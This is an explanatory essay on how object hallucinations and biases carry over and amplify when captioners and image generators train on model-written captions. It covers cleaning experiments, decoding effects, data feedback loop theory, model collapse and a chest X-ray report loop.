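To clean the data, they broke each description into objects, attributes and relations and had ChatGPT turn each piece into a question. Three VLMs answered the questions from the image. If their answers disagreed too much with the description, ChatGPT removed that piece and smoothed the sentence. They then fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl on the original and the cleaned data, starting each time from the same pretrained model, and had the results describe 500 new images. They also repeated the cleaning on MiniGPT-4's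 own, much smaller instruction set. The table gives the share of sentences that named an absent object:

| Comparison | Original training data | Cleaned training data | Output after original data | Output after cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, LLaVA data | 28.1% | 8.3% | 35.0% | 19.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA data | 28.1% | 8.3% | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| MiniGPT-4's own instruction set | 22.6% | 13.3% | 23.7% | 18.6% |

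Every model hallucinated less after training on cleaner data, which is good evidence that models inherit hallucinations from their training data. The figure for the output (35.0%) is higher than the figure for the training data (28.1%), but this isn't evidence that models amplify hallucinations. The two figures aren't comparable because Yu and colleagues checked the training data with an automatic detector and the output with human annotations of different images.

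The drops are somewhat easier to compare, because a constant bias in either measurement cancels out. The models' rates fell by 10 to 15 percentage points when the rate in the LLaVA data fell by about 20, and by about 5 when the rate in the smaller set fell by about 9. If anything, this suggests that only part of the difference in the training data carried over to the models. These are averages over all objects, so a particular error such as "fork" could still have grown. With only one round of training, the experiment could not show compounding.

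Yu and colleagues also tested the role of co-occurrence. They inserted commonly hallucinated objects into images of scenes where those objects are rare, and added these images, with a matching sentence, to the cleaned data. The share of sentences naming an absent object fell further, to 16.6% for MiniGPT-4 and 19.3% for mPLUG-Owl. This fits the idea that the models had learned to expect certain objects in certain scenes, although the added data may have helped in other ways.

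A weakness of the cleaning method is that it removed whatever the three VLMs could not confirm. This probably included some true details that were hard to see, so the new captions were easier to learn from as well as more accurate. The next experiment suggests this could matter a lot.

*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) started with detailed captions written by people. For each caption, the researchers generated questions about the details, had the model they planned to train answer each one several times, and removed the details it got wrong in more than 20% of its attempts. If the model often failed to count three limousines, for example, the caption would just say "vehicles". According to human raters, LLaVA-7B made false claims 33.4% of the time after fine-tuning on the full captions and 17.1% of the time after fine-tuning on the reduced ones.

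Training on accurate captions had therefore produced a captioner that hallucinated often, as in the example of the blurred forks. But most of the improvement from targeted removal may have come from training the model to give fewer details. Its captions shrank from 109 words to 55, and their coverage of the reference details fell from 48.1% to 31.8%. An automatic check found contradictions in 47.2% of the model's claims with full captions and 33.7% with targeted removal, but the rate was also only 34.7% when Yanuka and colleagues removed details at random.

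They also trained on captions by Gemini 1.5 Pro. LLaVA-7B then made false claims 19.3% of the time, far less often than after training on the longer human captions. For two smaller models, the source of the captions made almost no difference. The ratings cover only 20 images per model, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, they suggest that a captioner trained on another model's captions doesn't always hallucinate more than one trained on people's.

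Li, Zhou and colleagues provide a further sign that training adds errors. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe its own training images and compared the new captions with the ones it had learned from. By their count, the original captions contained almost no hallucinated objects, while the new ones contained many. The low count for the original captions seems to conflict with the 28.1% that Yu and colleagues found in LLaVA's data, probably because Li, Zhou and colleagues used the CHAIR method, which covers only 80 kinds of object. GPT-4 wrote the original captions from labels for those same objects, so it would rarely get them wrong, but it could still invent a napkin or a saltshaker. LLaVA-1.5's errors on the 80 kinds are therefore mostly new, though it could have inherited the habit of inventing other objects, such as napkins.

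*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022), an older study, reports that adding short captions of image regions to pretraining greatly reduced object hallucination. This agrees with the cleaning experiment and has the same complication, because the models also became more cautious and named slightly fewer objects per caption.

### What an image generator learns

An image generator works in the opposite direction, from caption to picture, so a false caption affects it differently. Most current generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a picture, and the model tries to predict that noise from the noisy picture $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the caption $c$. The loss is the average squared error:

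$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\right].$$

When the caption mentions a fork and the picture has none, the model gets a lower loss by restoring the bare tablecloth than by drawing a fork. If this happens often, the model can learn to give the word "fork" less weight, and later leave out forks that a user asked for. It can also learn to connect the word with what those pictures have in common, such as plates and glasses. A request for a fork on an office desk might then produce a plate as well.

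The error rate that matters for a generator differs from the one that matters for a captioner. A captioner learns how often captions say "fork" when a laid table has none, while a generator learns how often there is no fork when the caption says "fork". Suppose 1,000 captions correctly mention a fork, and the captions for 20 of 200 forkless tables also mention one. The error then occurs in 10% of the forkless tables, which is the captioner's rate, but in only 2% of the captions with "fork", which is the generator's. For rare objects, the generator's rate can be higher. If a captioner writes "oyster fork" for 1% of 10,000 ordinary tables, and only 50 pictures show a real one, two-thirds of the captions that mention an oyster fork are false.

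Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, measured how false captions affect a generator by adding errors deliberately. They took about 8,000 images with captions written by people and had a language model alter some of the captions. The altered ones were still mostly accurate but contained a few mistakes. They fine-tuned the generator PixArt-α on different proportions of correct and altered captions, with and without extra captions for parts of the image. A benchmark then scored how well its pictures matched prompts about colors, shapes, textures and the relations between objects:

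| Share of correct captions | Score with the main caption only | Score with three extra captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.238 | 0.300 |
| 25% | 0.257 | 0.314 |
| 50% | 0.283 | 0.324 |
| 75% | 0.299 | 0.336 |
| 100% | 0.320 | 0.347 |

The score rose fairly steadily with accuracy. Correct main captions alone also did better than altered main captions with three extra captions, even though the larger set contained nearly three times as many nouns. The color score fell from 0.344 with correct captions to 0.184 when all were altered, which is consistent with the generator learning to rely less on color words. A language model made the alterations, so they didn't reflect a captioner's habits and were probably closer to random errors than to systematic ones. Random errors may do more lasting damage to a generator than to a captioner, because they weaken the connection between a word and its picture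 even when no false connection forms.

*Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* used the errors that real captioners make. The team took 400,000 web images and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately on three sets of captions: the original web texts, captions by LLaVA-1.6, and captions by Share-Captioner. GPT-4o checked the objects named in a sample of 1,000 images, and the generators then drew pictures for 800 prompts about position, color, quantity and other features:

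| Captions | Average length | Objects judged absent | Prompts followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 10 words | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 118 words | 17.0% | 38.8% |
| Share-Captioner | 154 words | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Share-Captioner had the highest hallucination rate, yet training on its captions produced the best generator. This doesn't mean hallucinations helped, because the captioners' rates were close together and Share-Captioner's captions were also the longest. Without accurate captions of similar length for comparison, we can't tell how much damage the hallucinations did.

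The team also compared the predictions of generators that started from the same model and trained on different captions. The gap between the predictions grew at first and then levelled off. The team interprets this as evidence that training does not smooth out differences in caption quality. However, identical models trained on different texts will normally move apart, even if both texts are accurate. The levelling off also happened within one training run, so it doesn't show that errors would level off over several generations of models.

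A third experiment came closer to isolating the effect of hallucinations. The team reduced the influence of words that a VLM considered likely from the text alone, because these were more often hallucinated. The share of prompts that the trained model followed rose by 1.5 percentage points with either captioner, so hallucinated words may have done some harm. But with LLaVA's captions, success on prompts about quantity fell from 21% to 12%, and changing the threshold for suspicious words could erase the overall gain. The paper also cites earlier work in which slightly corrupting the captions improved diffusion models.

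Even an accurate captioner can produce captions that name objects missing from the training image. Developers often crop images for training, so a caption written for the full picture may mention a fork that the crop has cut off. *i1* (2026), which describes an openly documented image generator, repeats an earlier suggestion that such mismatches may lead generators to draw partial objects. In its own test, captioning the cropped images instead of the full ones made little difference to performance. The test used ImageNet photographs, which usually show their main subject near the center, so cropping probably removed few of the objects that the captions named.

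## When an inherited error grows, levels off or fades

The cleaning experiments lasted one round, so they show that captioners inherit errors but not what happens after five or ten rounds. Whether the number of errors grows, levels off or falls depends on how many old errors each captioner repeats and how many new ones it adds. The fate of a single association, such as the false fork, also depends on how the captioner chooses words from its learned probabilities.

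### Old errors and new ones

As an illustration, let $h(t)$ be the share of false object mentions in the captions of generation $t$, and suppose that

$$h(t+1) = a + b \cdot h(t).$$

Here $a$ is the error rate of a captioner trained on perfect captions, and $b$ is the share of errors in its training captions that a captioner passes on. With $a$ = 5% and $b$ = 0.5, the first captioner gets 5% of its object mentions wrong. The next three reach 7.5%, 8.75% and 9.4%, and the rate levels off at 10%. At that point, each captioner drops half of the errors in its training captions (five percentage points) and adds five points of its own. In general, the rate settles at $a/(1-b)$ if $b$ is below 1.

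Now suppose half of the training captions in every generation are written by people and contain no errors. The inherited part is then half as large, and the rate settles at about 6.7%. More human captions could not bring the rate below 5%, because the captioner itself introduces that 5%.

The rate keeps rising if $b$ is 1 or more. When $b$ is exactly 1, no old errors disappear and the rate rises by five points every round. When $b$ is above 1, each increase is larger than the last.

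The cleaning experiment by Yu and colleagues gives a rough idea of $b$ for real models. For each percentage point that cleaning removed from the training data's hallucination rate, the rate in the models' output fell by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A loop with these values would level off, although $b$ could be higher for a particular error.

It is hard to tell from a short experiment whether a rate will level off or keep rising. With $a$ = 1% and $b$ = 0.9, the rate also settles at 10%, but five generations after the first captioner it has reached only 4.7%. With $b$ = 1, where the rate keeps rising, it would be 6% by then, and both would look like steady growth on a graph.

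Better captioners can also lower the hallucination rate. If a sharper image encoder reduced $a$ from 5% to 2% and $b$ stayed at 0.5, the rate would settle at 4% instead of 10%. Hallucination could therefore decline along a chain of improving models even though each model inherits errors from the previous one.

### How the choice of words amplifies an error

The recursion uses the same $b$ for every error, but a captioner may repeat common errors more faithfully than rare ones because of decoding, the rule by which a model picks words from its probabilities.

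Suppose 60% of the training captions for a certain kind of table scene with no fork mention a fork, and the next captioner learns this share exactly. If it samples words according to their probabilities (plain sampling), the error rate stays at 60%. A 40% error rate would also stay the same.

Developers often sharpen the probabilities by setting a number called the temperature below 1. When there are two options, this raises the odds, $p/(1-p)$, to the power of one divided by the temperature. At a temperature of two-thirds, the power is 1.5:

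$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \left(\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right)^{1.5}.$$

If every generation does this, the share of captions with a false fork changes as follows:

| Generation | Starting at 60% | Starting at 40% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 89% | 11% | under 0.01% |

An error grows if it appears in most captions and vanishes if it appears in a minority of them. At a temperature of zero, the captioner always picks the most probable word (greedy decoding), so an error in 60% of captions reaches 100% in a single round, while an error in 40% disappears. Neither can compound after that round.

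An error that is rare overall can still appear in most captions of one kind of scene, as in the earlier example of folded napkins. Suppose 100 of 1,000 forkless tables have folded napkins. The training captions mention a fork for 60 of those 100 tables and 40 of the other 900, which is 10% overall. A captioner that recognizes folded napkins and decodes greedily will mention a fork for all 100 tables that have them and none of the others. The overall rate is still 10%, so a researcher who tracked only that rate would see no change.

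An error can grow without being in the majority if the true captions are split among several alternatives. Suppose "beside the plate is a" is followed by "fork" in 40% of captions, "glass" in 35% and "napkin" in 25%, and only "fork" is false. With the same sharpening, "fork" rises to 43% after one round and about 72% after five.

Beam search, another common method, keeps several of the most probable partial texts as it writes, then picks the most probable complete one. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, argue that both greedy decoding and beam search over-represent common patterns even if the model has learned its data perfectly. A model trained on that output then learns the exaggerated pattern.

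Plain sampling preserves an error's share only on average. If a captioner that has learned to mention a nonexistent fork 10% of the time writes captions for 1,000 tables without forks, chance typically moves that share by about one percentage point. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that when each model trains only on a fixed number of samples from the last one, a single option eventually takes over. Each option's probability of taking over equals its original share, so the false fork would take over in one chain out of ten and disappear in the other nine. But by the paper's formula, reaching one of these outcomes would take an average of 360 generations or more in this example, so chance drift hardly matters for a common error in a chain of five models.

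### A limit on amplification

People usually still write some of the captions while models write the rest. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) analyzed this situation in *Data Feedback Loops*. In their main example, some users of a photo site let a model tag their pictures, others write their own tags, and the developer later retrains the model on all the tagged pictures.

The process begins with a set of human-labelled images. In each round, people label $m$ new images and the latest model labels another $k$. The developer adds both groups to the existing data and trains the next model on everything. The new images always come from the same distribution, on the assumption that the model's labels don't affect which pictures people take.

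Taori and Hashimoto track one statistic of the labels from round to round. It could be the share of images labelled "dog" or, for captions, the share of photos of tables without forks whose captions mention a fork. They call a training method consistently calibrated if this statistic is nearly the same in a model's output as in its training labels, meaning that the expected difference is at most $\delta$ however the training images are labelled.

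A calibrated captioner can still be inaccurate. If 10% of the training captions for forkless tables mention a fork and the captioner mentions one at the same rate, its calibration error is zero. In effect, $\delta$ limits how much one generation can amplify or weaken an error.

Their theorem limits how far the model's statistic can move from the human one, however many rounds there are:

$$\text{expected difference from human labels} \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

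A simplified calculation shows where the factor comes from. Suppose the training data mention false forks $D$ percentage points more often than human captions do. The next model can exceed the human rate by $D + \delta$. In the long run, model labels make up a share $k/(m+k)$ of the data, and only they contribute to the excess, so

$$D = \frac{k}{m+k}(D + \delta), \quad \text{which gives} \quad D = \frac{k}{m}\,\delta.$$

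Adding the last model's own $\delta$ gives the limit in the theorem. This is the earlier recursion with $a = \delta$ and $b = k/(m+k)$.

The limit is five times $\delta$ if models write 80% of the new labels, and twice $\delta$ if they write half. If people add no labels, as when a developer replaces every caption in each round, $m$ is zero and the formula gives no limit.

The theorem also requires that the calibration error not increase as the dataset grows. For the proof, Taori and Hashimoto treat the whole dataset as newly drawn in each round. Bias is measured against human labels, so a false fork that people also mention doesn't count. $\delta$ is hard to know because it covers every possible labelling of the images. Taori and Hashimoto estimated it from the first model's error, and their estimate may be too low.

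### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto first tested an image classifier on a set in which half of the pictures showed dogs. The pictures came from an image generator, but their distribution stayed fixed. The training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the classifier labelled "dog" rose by 0.8 percentage points when models wrote 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they wrote half.

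The classifier always chose the most probable label, which might be expected to cause more amplification. Taori and Hashimoto propose that amplification was smaller because a classifier that fits its training labels almost perfectly can behave like a sampler. Its predictions reproduce the mix of training labels among images that it cannot easily distinguish. Experiments support this conjecture, but it is not a general law.

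A rising accuracy score doesn't rule out a growing bias. Accuracy improved here by 1.6 points with 80% model labels and 2.4 points with 50%, because the dataset was growing. When Taori and Hashimoto held the training set at its original size, the dog bias grew more.

The second test, which is closer to captioning, used imSitu, a dataset of photographs labeled with the activity, such as cooking, and the people and objects involved. Taori and Hashimoto took the activities in which 60% to 80% of the human labels were female. The human labels for these activities averaged about 70% female, but the first model predicted "female" about 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that rate was 97% when models supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when they supplied half. For activities with mostly male labels, the bias toward "male" grew.

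This is clear amplification of an association between a scene and a label, but most of it came from the first model, which was trained only on human labels and added 20 percentage points. The next 16 rounds added at most seven. New human labels did little to stop it. When people supplied half of the new labels, human labels still made up about 60% of all the data after 16 rounds, yet the model's predictions were far more skewed than that data. The theorem also gives no useful limit here, because five times a calibration error of 20 points is 100 points.

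For the third test, they fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, to complete sentences from the web. They compared beam search with nucleus sampling, which samples from the most probable words that together make up 90% of the probability. They measured toxic completions and quotation marks, which were common in repetitive text. Models wrote 80% of the new completions:

| Measure | Decoding | First model | After 13 rounds |
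|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | Nucleus sampling | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic completions | Beam search | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion | Nucleus sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per completion | Beam search | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Beam search made a common habit more common and a less common one rarer, much as in the toy model. The result for quotation marks exceeded the theorem's limit, probably because the true calibration error was larger than the estimate. In the original data, 23% of completions were toxic, so both methods produced a smaller share of toxic completions than the data from the start.

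Taori and Hashimoto then trained the beam-search model for five times as long, so that it overfitted its data and behaved more like a sampler. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, which supports their explanation. But overfitting isn't an attractive remedy, because it made the model much worse at predicting new text and more likely to copy. Before any feedback, 25% of the overfitted model's five-word sequences were copied from its training data, compared with 11% for the ordinary beam-search model.

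None of these tests used a captioner, but they show that feedback on a fixed distribution of images can be nearly harmless or quite harmful, depending on how closely a model reproduces the proportions in its training data.

### Where model collapse comes from

Much of the worry about training on model output comes from research on model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) attributes collapse to three kinds of error. The main one is statistical error, which arises because a finite sample can miss rare cases. If "oyster fork" appears in one caption out of 10,000, a sample of 10,000 captions has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the term cannot bring it back.

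Another kind of error arises when the model is too simple for the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters may peak in the empty space between them. The training procedure, such as the choice of loss, can also introduce errors. In early collapse, rare cases disappear. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

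Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model. Each generation of the model continued passages of real Wikipedia text, and the next generation trained on those continuations. This resembles a real-image loop, with the real passages in place of images. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model would assign a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colors.

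The test used beam search, so decoding may explain some of the narrowing. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports related experiments on children's stories. When each generation's text replaced the previous generation's, error grew faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

### Replacing data or adding to it

Keeping old data in the training set makes a large difference. In *Model Collapse Demystified*, Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024) study a mathematical version of relabelling. Each input is a list of numbers, and its true label is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise. Each model estimates the weights, then labels inputs for the next model. The inputs are like images and the labels are like captions, though a real caption is far more complicated than one number.

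If each model trains only on its predecessor's labels, the noise adds up and the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations $n$. Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyze the same model but keep all the earlier data, including the original labels. They use the same inputs in every generation. The error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right),$$

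where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $d$ is the number of weights and $T$ is the number of examples per generation. The noise from generation $i$ affects only $1/i$ of the data at that point, so its effect on the squared error shrinks to $1/i^2$. The sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many generations there are.

This result relies on the errors being random, so that they partly cancel. A systematic error doesn't cancel. If every generation shifts the labels by the same amount in the same direction, the formula for the estimated weights gives a total shift proportional to $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/n$, which has no upper limit. The table shows both kinds of error as multiples of their value in the first generation:

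| Generations | Random error, old data replaced | Random error, old data kept | Systematic shift, old data replaced | Systematic shift, old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | 5 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 10 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 100 | 5.19 |

Keeping the old data therefore helps a lot in both cases, but it doesn't put a limit on a false fork that every captioner adds independently. A steady supply of new human captions would, as in Taori and Hashimoto's theorem. Larger synthetic samples reduce the new randomness in each round, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) identifies as the main cause of collapse, but they don't reduce an error that all the captioners share.

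Experiments broadly agree with the theory for random errors. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the training stories with model-written ones in each round, language models got worse at predicting the original stories. When they kept the earlier stories and added the new ones, the models stayed as good or improved. For an image generator trained on faces, keeping the earlier data slowed the deterioration but didn't stop it. The later faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

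Keeping all the earlier data also means that each model trains on more data than the last. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested a compromise that keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. In five settings, including two with language models, the error on real data was higher than when models trained on all the data but lower than when new data replaced the old, and it usually levelled off.

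### Why researchers disagree about collapse

Some researchers consider collapse a serious threat, while others think ordinary practice avoids it. They disagree partly because they define collapse differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. In one experiment with generated faces, a measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the models had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that keeping data avoids collapse, because the error stopped growing.

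Similarly, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Collapse here means that synthetic data do lasting harm however large the dataset becomes, but the harm doesn't have to grow with every generation. Both sides could therefore be right about the false fork. If a fixed share of the captions comes from a captioner that invents forks, collecting more in the same proportions won't remove the error, but the error needn't grow.

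The rest of the dispute is about which conditions are realistic. Schaeffer and colleagues object that many alarming results assume developers delete all earlier data after each generation of models, whereas old pages stay on the internet. They expect average performance to hold up but some rare content to disappear. Seddik and colleagues are more cautious and recommend using much less generated data than original data.

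The objection about deletion is weaker for captions than for ordinary text. The original alt text may still exist, but developers who recaption often leave it out on purpose, as GPIC's developers did, so the new captions replace the old ones in the training data. But Schaeffer and colleagues also expect synthetic data to improve as models do, and the large drop in unsupported claims that Oh and colleagues measured fits that expectation.

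The type of synthetic data matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that models trained for one round on a mix of rephrased web text and natural text showed no sign of degradation at foreseeable scales. It also reports that synthetic textbooks often made models worse, in a pattern that resembled collapse. A captioner that reads the alt text along with the image is doing something like rephrasing, whereas one that sees only the image has to rely on it alone to keep the caption accurate.

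### Lost details and invented ones

Collapse theory mainly explains how rare content disappears. In a caption, that usually means an omission, which makes the caption less informative but not false. For example, "oyster fork" becomes "fork", or the caption stops mentioning the fork.

This kind of training loop could even lower the hallucination rate, because captioners that gradually stop mentioning small and doubtful objects will also invent fewer of them. Detecting that they also leave out more real objects would require measuring coverage.

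One of the eight definitions of collapse does concern what Schaeffer and colleagues call "hallucinated data", meaning output that the original distribution would not contain, such as the jackrabbits with oddly colored tails. A false fork is different, because "A plate with a fork beside it" is an ordinary caption that is wrong only for a picture without a fork. A test of the captions alone, such as measuring their probability under an earlier language model, would probably miss the error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues likewise list the amplification of earlier models' artifacts as separate from growing error or lost variety.

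An omission turns into a fabrication only if the captioner replaces the missing detail with a false one. Suppose a few pictures show tables laid with chopsticks, and the word "chopsticks" gradually disappears from the captions. If the captioner has learned to describe what lies beside every plate, it will use another word, most likely "fork". If it ends the sentence earlier instead, the caption loses the chopsticks but gains no false detail.

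Captioners can also mention forks that aren't in the image without model collapse, because of objects that often appear together, an image encoder that blurs detail, or the decoding method. Repeated training on model-written captions can therefore repeat or strengthen these errors even while rare content survives.

Repeated training on generated data doesn't always destroy structure. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a mathematical model of learners who teach each other, and predicts that the data can settle into a stable, structured form over generations. If captions behave similarly, regular patterns should survive best, including regular errors such as reporting a fork beside every folded napkin, whether or not one is there.

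### What a fixed real image changes

In a text-only loop with full replacement, models have no access to the original data after the first generation, whereas in a real-image loop every captioner receives the original photographs as input. If a photograph shows a plate with no fork beside it, that remains true however many captions mention a fork. A captioner with a good image encoder can therefore give "fork" a lower probability than its training captions would suggest for laid tables in general. In the simple recursion, this lowers $b$.

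Reusing the same images can also stop losses from building up. Dohmatob and colleagues show this in a noise-free version of their model, where each labeller has too few examples to learn all the weights. With half as many examples as weights, the first generation loses half of the original signal (measured by the squared size of the weights). Later generations lose nothing more if they label the same inputs. If they label new inputs, each one misses a different part of the signal, and the total loss grows from 50% to 75%, 88% and 94%.

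The predictions in this model shrink towards zero, so it describes lost information rather than invented objects. It still suggests that laboratory loops with a fixed set of images may degrade captions less than real chains, in which a new captioner often describes new images.

Reusing images may also have a disadvantage, because a captioner that had memorized its training captions would repeat even their random slips when it described the same pictures again. With new pictures, most of those slips would disappear. Memorization doesn't seem to be the main problem, since LLaVA-1.5 invented many new objects when Li, Zhou and colleagues had it describe its own training images.

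However, a real image can correct an inherited error only if the captioner uses it. If the captioner wrongly reports a fork whenever it sees folded napkins, the napkins will prompt the same mistake in every generation. If the image encoder can't make out thin objects, the photograph won't help in later generations any more than it did in the first.

The image can't restore everything that the captions have lost. It never showed the photographer's name, and a captioner can't learn the term "oyster fork" just from seeing one. If the term has disappeared from the training captions, the captioner can know it only from earlier training.

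When the images stay the same, a researcher can check any generation's captions against the original image, as when a chest X-ray captioner retrains on its own reports. In the loops with BLIP-2 and Stable Diffusion, the images can change along with the captions.

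## A captioner retrained only on its own reports

A radiology report is a kind of caption in which a doctor describes what an X-ray shows. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used such reports to run a real-image loop. The first model learned from human-written reports, and each later model learned only from its predecessor's reports on the same 9,781 chest X-rays. The fourth-generation model wrote fewer than a hundred different reports for all those images, and nearly all of them described a healthy chest.

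He and colleagues conclude that the captioner did harm by leaving out disease rather than inventing it. They also say that it eventually reported a collapsed lung in 95% of the X-rays, which they call hallucination, but this figure is probably a counting error. If it were correct, it would be a dramatic case of a false association growing in a loop.

### How the loop worked

The X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. The captioner was R2GenGPT, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built by joining an image encoder to the language model Llama 2. In the version that He and colleagues chose, the language model never changes. Training adjusts only about 5 million parameters, in the image encoder and the layer that passes its output to the language model.

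Generation 0 trained on reports written by radiologists. It then wrote a report for every training image, and generation 1 trained only on those reports. The process repeated up to generation 4. He and colleagues appear to have started each generation from the same pretrained parameters. They describe this design for the study as a whole and detail it for their text-only models, but their description of the captioner's training only refers to the same protocol.

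With a restart, an error can reach the next generation only through the reports, so the loop isolates the effect of the captions. The restart also makes the task harder, because the image encoder originally learned from everyday photographs and each generation must learn to read X-rays from the previous one's reports.

The captioner used beam search with three candidate texts, which favors common wording. It also had to write between 80 and 120 tokens, which helps explain why the average length stayed at about 68 words.

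To measure missed disease, He and colleagues searched the generated reports for keywords for five critical findings: pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They checked the 30 characters before each keyword for a negation such as "no". The correct answers came from CheXpert, a program that extracts findings from the radiologist's original report.

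### Four generations later

| Measure | Baseline | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Different words used | 8,186 | 94 |
| Unique reports | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Images described as normal | 40.1% or 60% | 95.2% |
| False reassurance ("no acute findings" despite critical disease) | 13.3% | 40.3% |
| Critical findings detected, average of five | 80% | 8% |
| Pleural effusion detected where present | 83% | near 0% |
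| Pneumothorax detected where present | 82% | 30% |
| Pneumothorax "detected", all images | 34.2% | 95.2% |
| Reports with fabricated content | about 20% | about 20% |

If the figure for unique reports covers all 9,781 images, the last model wrote only about 88 different reports. Detection rates for consolidation, edema and cardiomegaly all fell below 10%, so having the same real X-rays as input did not prevent collapse.

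The false reassurance rate of 40.3% understates the problem because it seems to be a share of all reports, including those on patients with no critical disease. Since 95.2% of reports described a normal image, 54.9% of all reports (95.2% minus 40.3%) must be normal reports on images without critical findings. At most 45.1% of the images can then have shown a critical finding, and the captioner gave false reassurance for at least 89% of those. This agrees with the average detection rate of 8%.

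The alternative reading, that 40.3% is a share of the images with critical disease, doesn't work. Those images could then make up at most 8% of the total, but Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, found pleural effusion alone in 23% of the collection's reports. (Both calculations assume that "normal" and "no acute findings" mean the same thing in the two counts.)

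The 80% baseline is harder to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' own test, the same version of R2GenGPT found only 35% of labelled findings, averaged over 14 categories. Perhaps He and colleagues measured detection on the training images, whose reports generation 0 had already trained on 20 times. Or the baseline might be the radiologists' own reports. In a table for one of the text-only models, the row that should describe the baseline model is labelled "Authentic clinical text". If the baseline here is also human text, part of the fall from 80% to 8% happened when the first model learned from human reports, before any model trained on another's output. That would match Taori and Hashimoto's photo-labelling test, where most of the bias appeared in the first model.

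Still, the loop clearly made descriptions of a normal chest more common, from roughly half of the reports to nearly all of them. Each generation was trained on the previous generation's reports for the same images, so a rise from one generation to the next is amplification. Beam search would be expected to amplify the most common kind of report, and Wang and colleagues note that normal cases are already over-represented in such data.

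### Did the captioner invent collapsed lungs?

Taken literally, the rise in pneumothorax "detection" from 34.2% to 95.2% contradicts the other results. The last model described 95.2% of images as normal. If it also reported a pneumothorax in 95.2% of images, then at least 90% of its reports described both a normal chest and a collapsed lung.

The hallucination rate doesn't fit either. Pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) is present in about 5% of MIMIC-CXR images, according to counts in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026). If the 9,781 images were similar, about 90% of the last model's reports would contain an invented pneumothorax, yet He and colleagues put the rate of fabricated content at about 20% throughout. For 95.2% of all reports to mention pneumothorax when the captioner detects only 30% of real cases, it would have to report one in about 99% of patients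 who don't have it.

A much simpler explanation is that the count included phrases such as "no pneumothorax", which radiologists often write. Johnson and colleagues found that 4.1% of MIMIC-CXR reports state that there is a pneumothorax and 18.6% state that there isn't. When a radiologist checked 687 reports by hand, 226 of them (33%) mentioned pneumothorax, and 179 of those said there was none. That 33% is close to the baseline of 34.2%, though the match may be a coincidence, because the sample deliberately included many patients with disease. In any case, 34.2% is far too high to be the rate of actual pneumothorax.

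The count for pleural effusion supports this explanation. He and colleagues report that effusion rates stayed stable across all images, even though detection of real effusions fell to almost zero. Mentions of pneumonia, edema, cardiomegaly and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) declined towards zero. A plain word search would produce this pattern if the reports converged on a stock sentence such as "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax".

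The methods describe the check for negations only for the detection of real cases, so they don't settle the matter. Even that check can fail. *LLM-RadJudge* (2024) includes a normal report with the sentence "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or evidence of pneumothorax is seen." The "No" is within 30 characters of "consolidation" and "pleural effusion", but 55 characters before "pneumothorax". A program that looks back only 30 characters would correctly ignore the first two findings but wrongly count pneumothorax as present. This could explain why pneumothorax detection held up at 30% when detection of the other findings collapsed. If so, the true figure is even lower.

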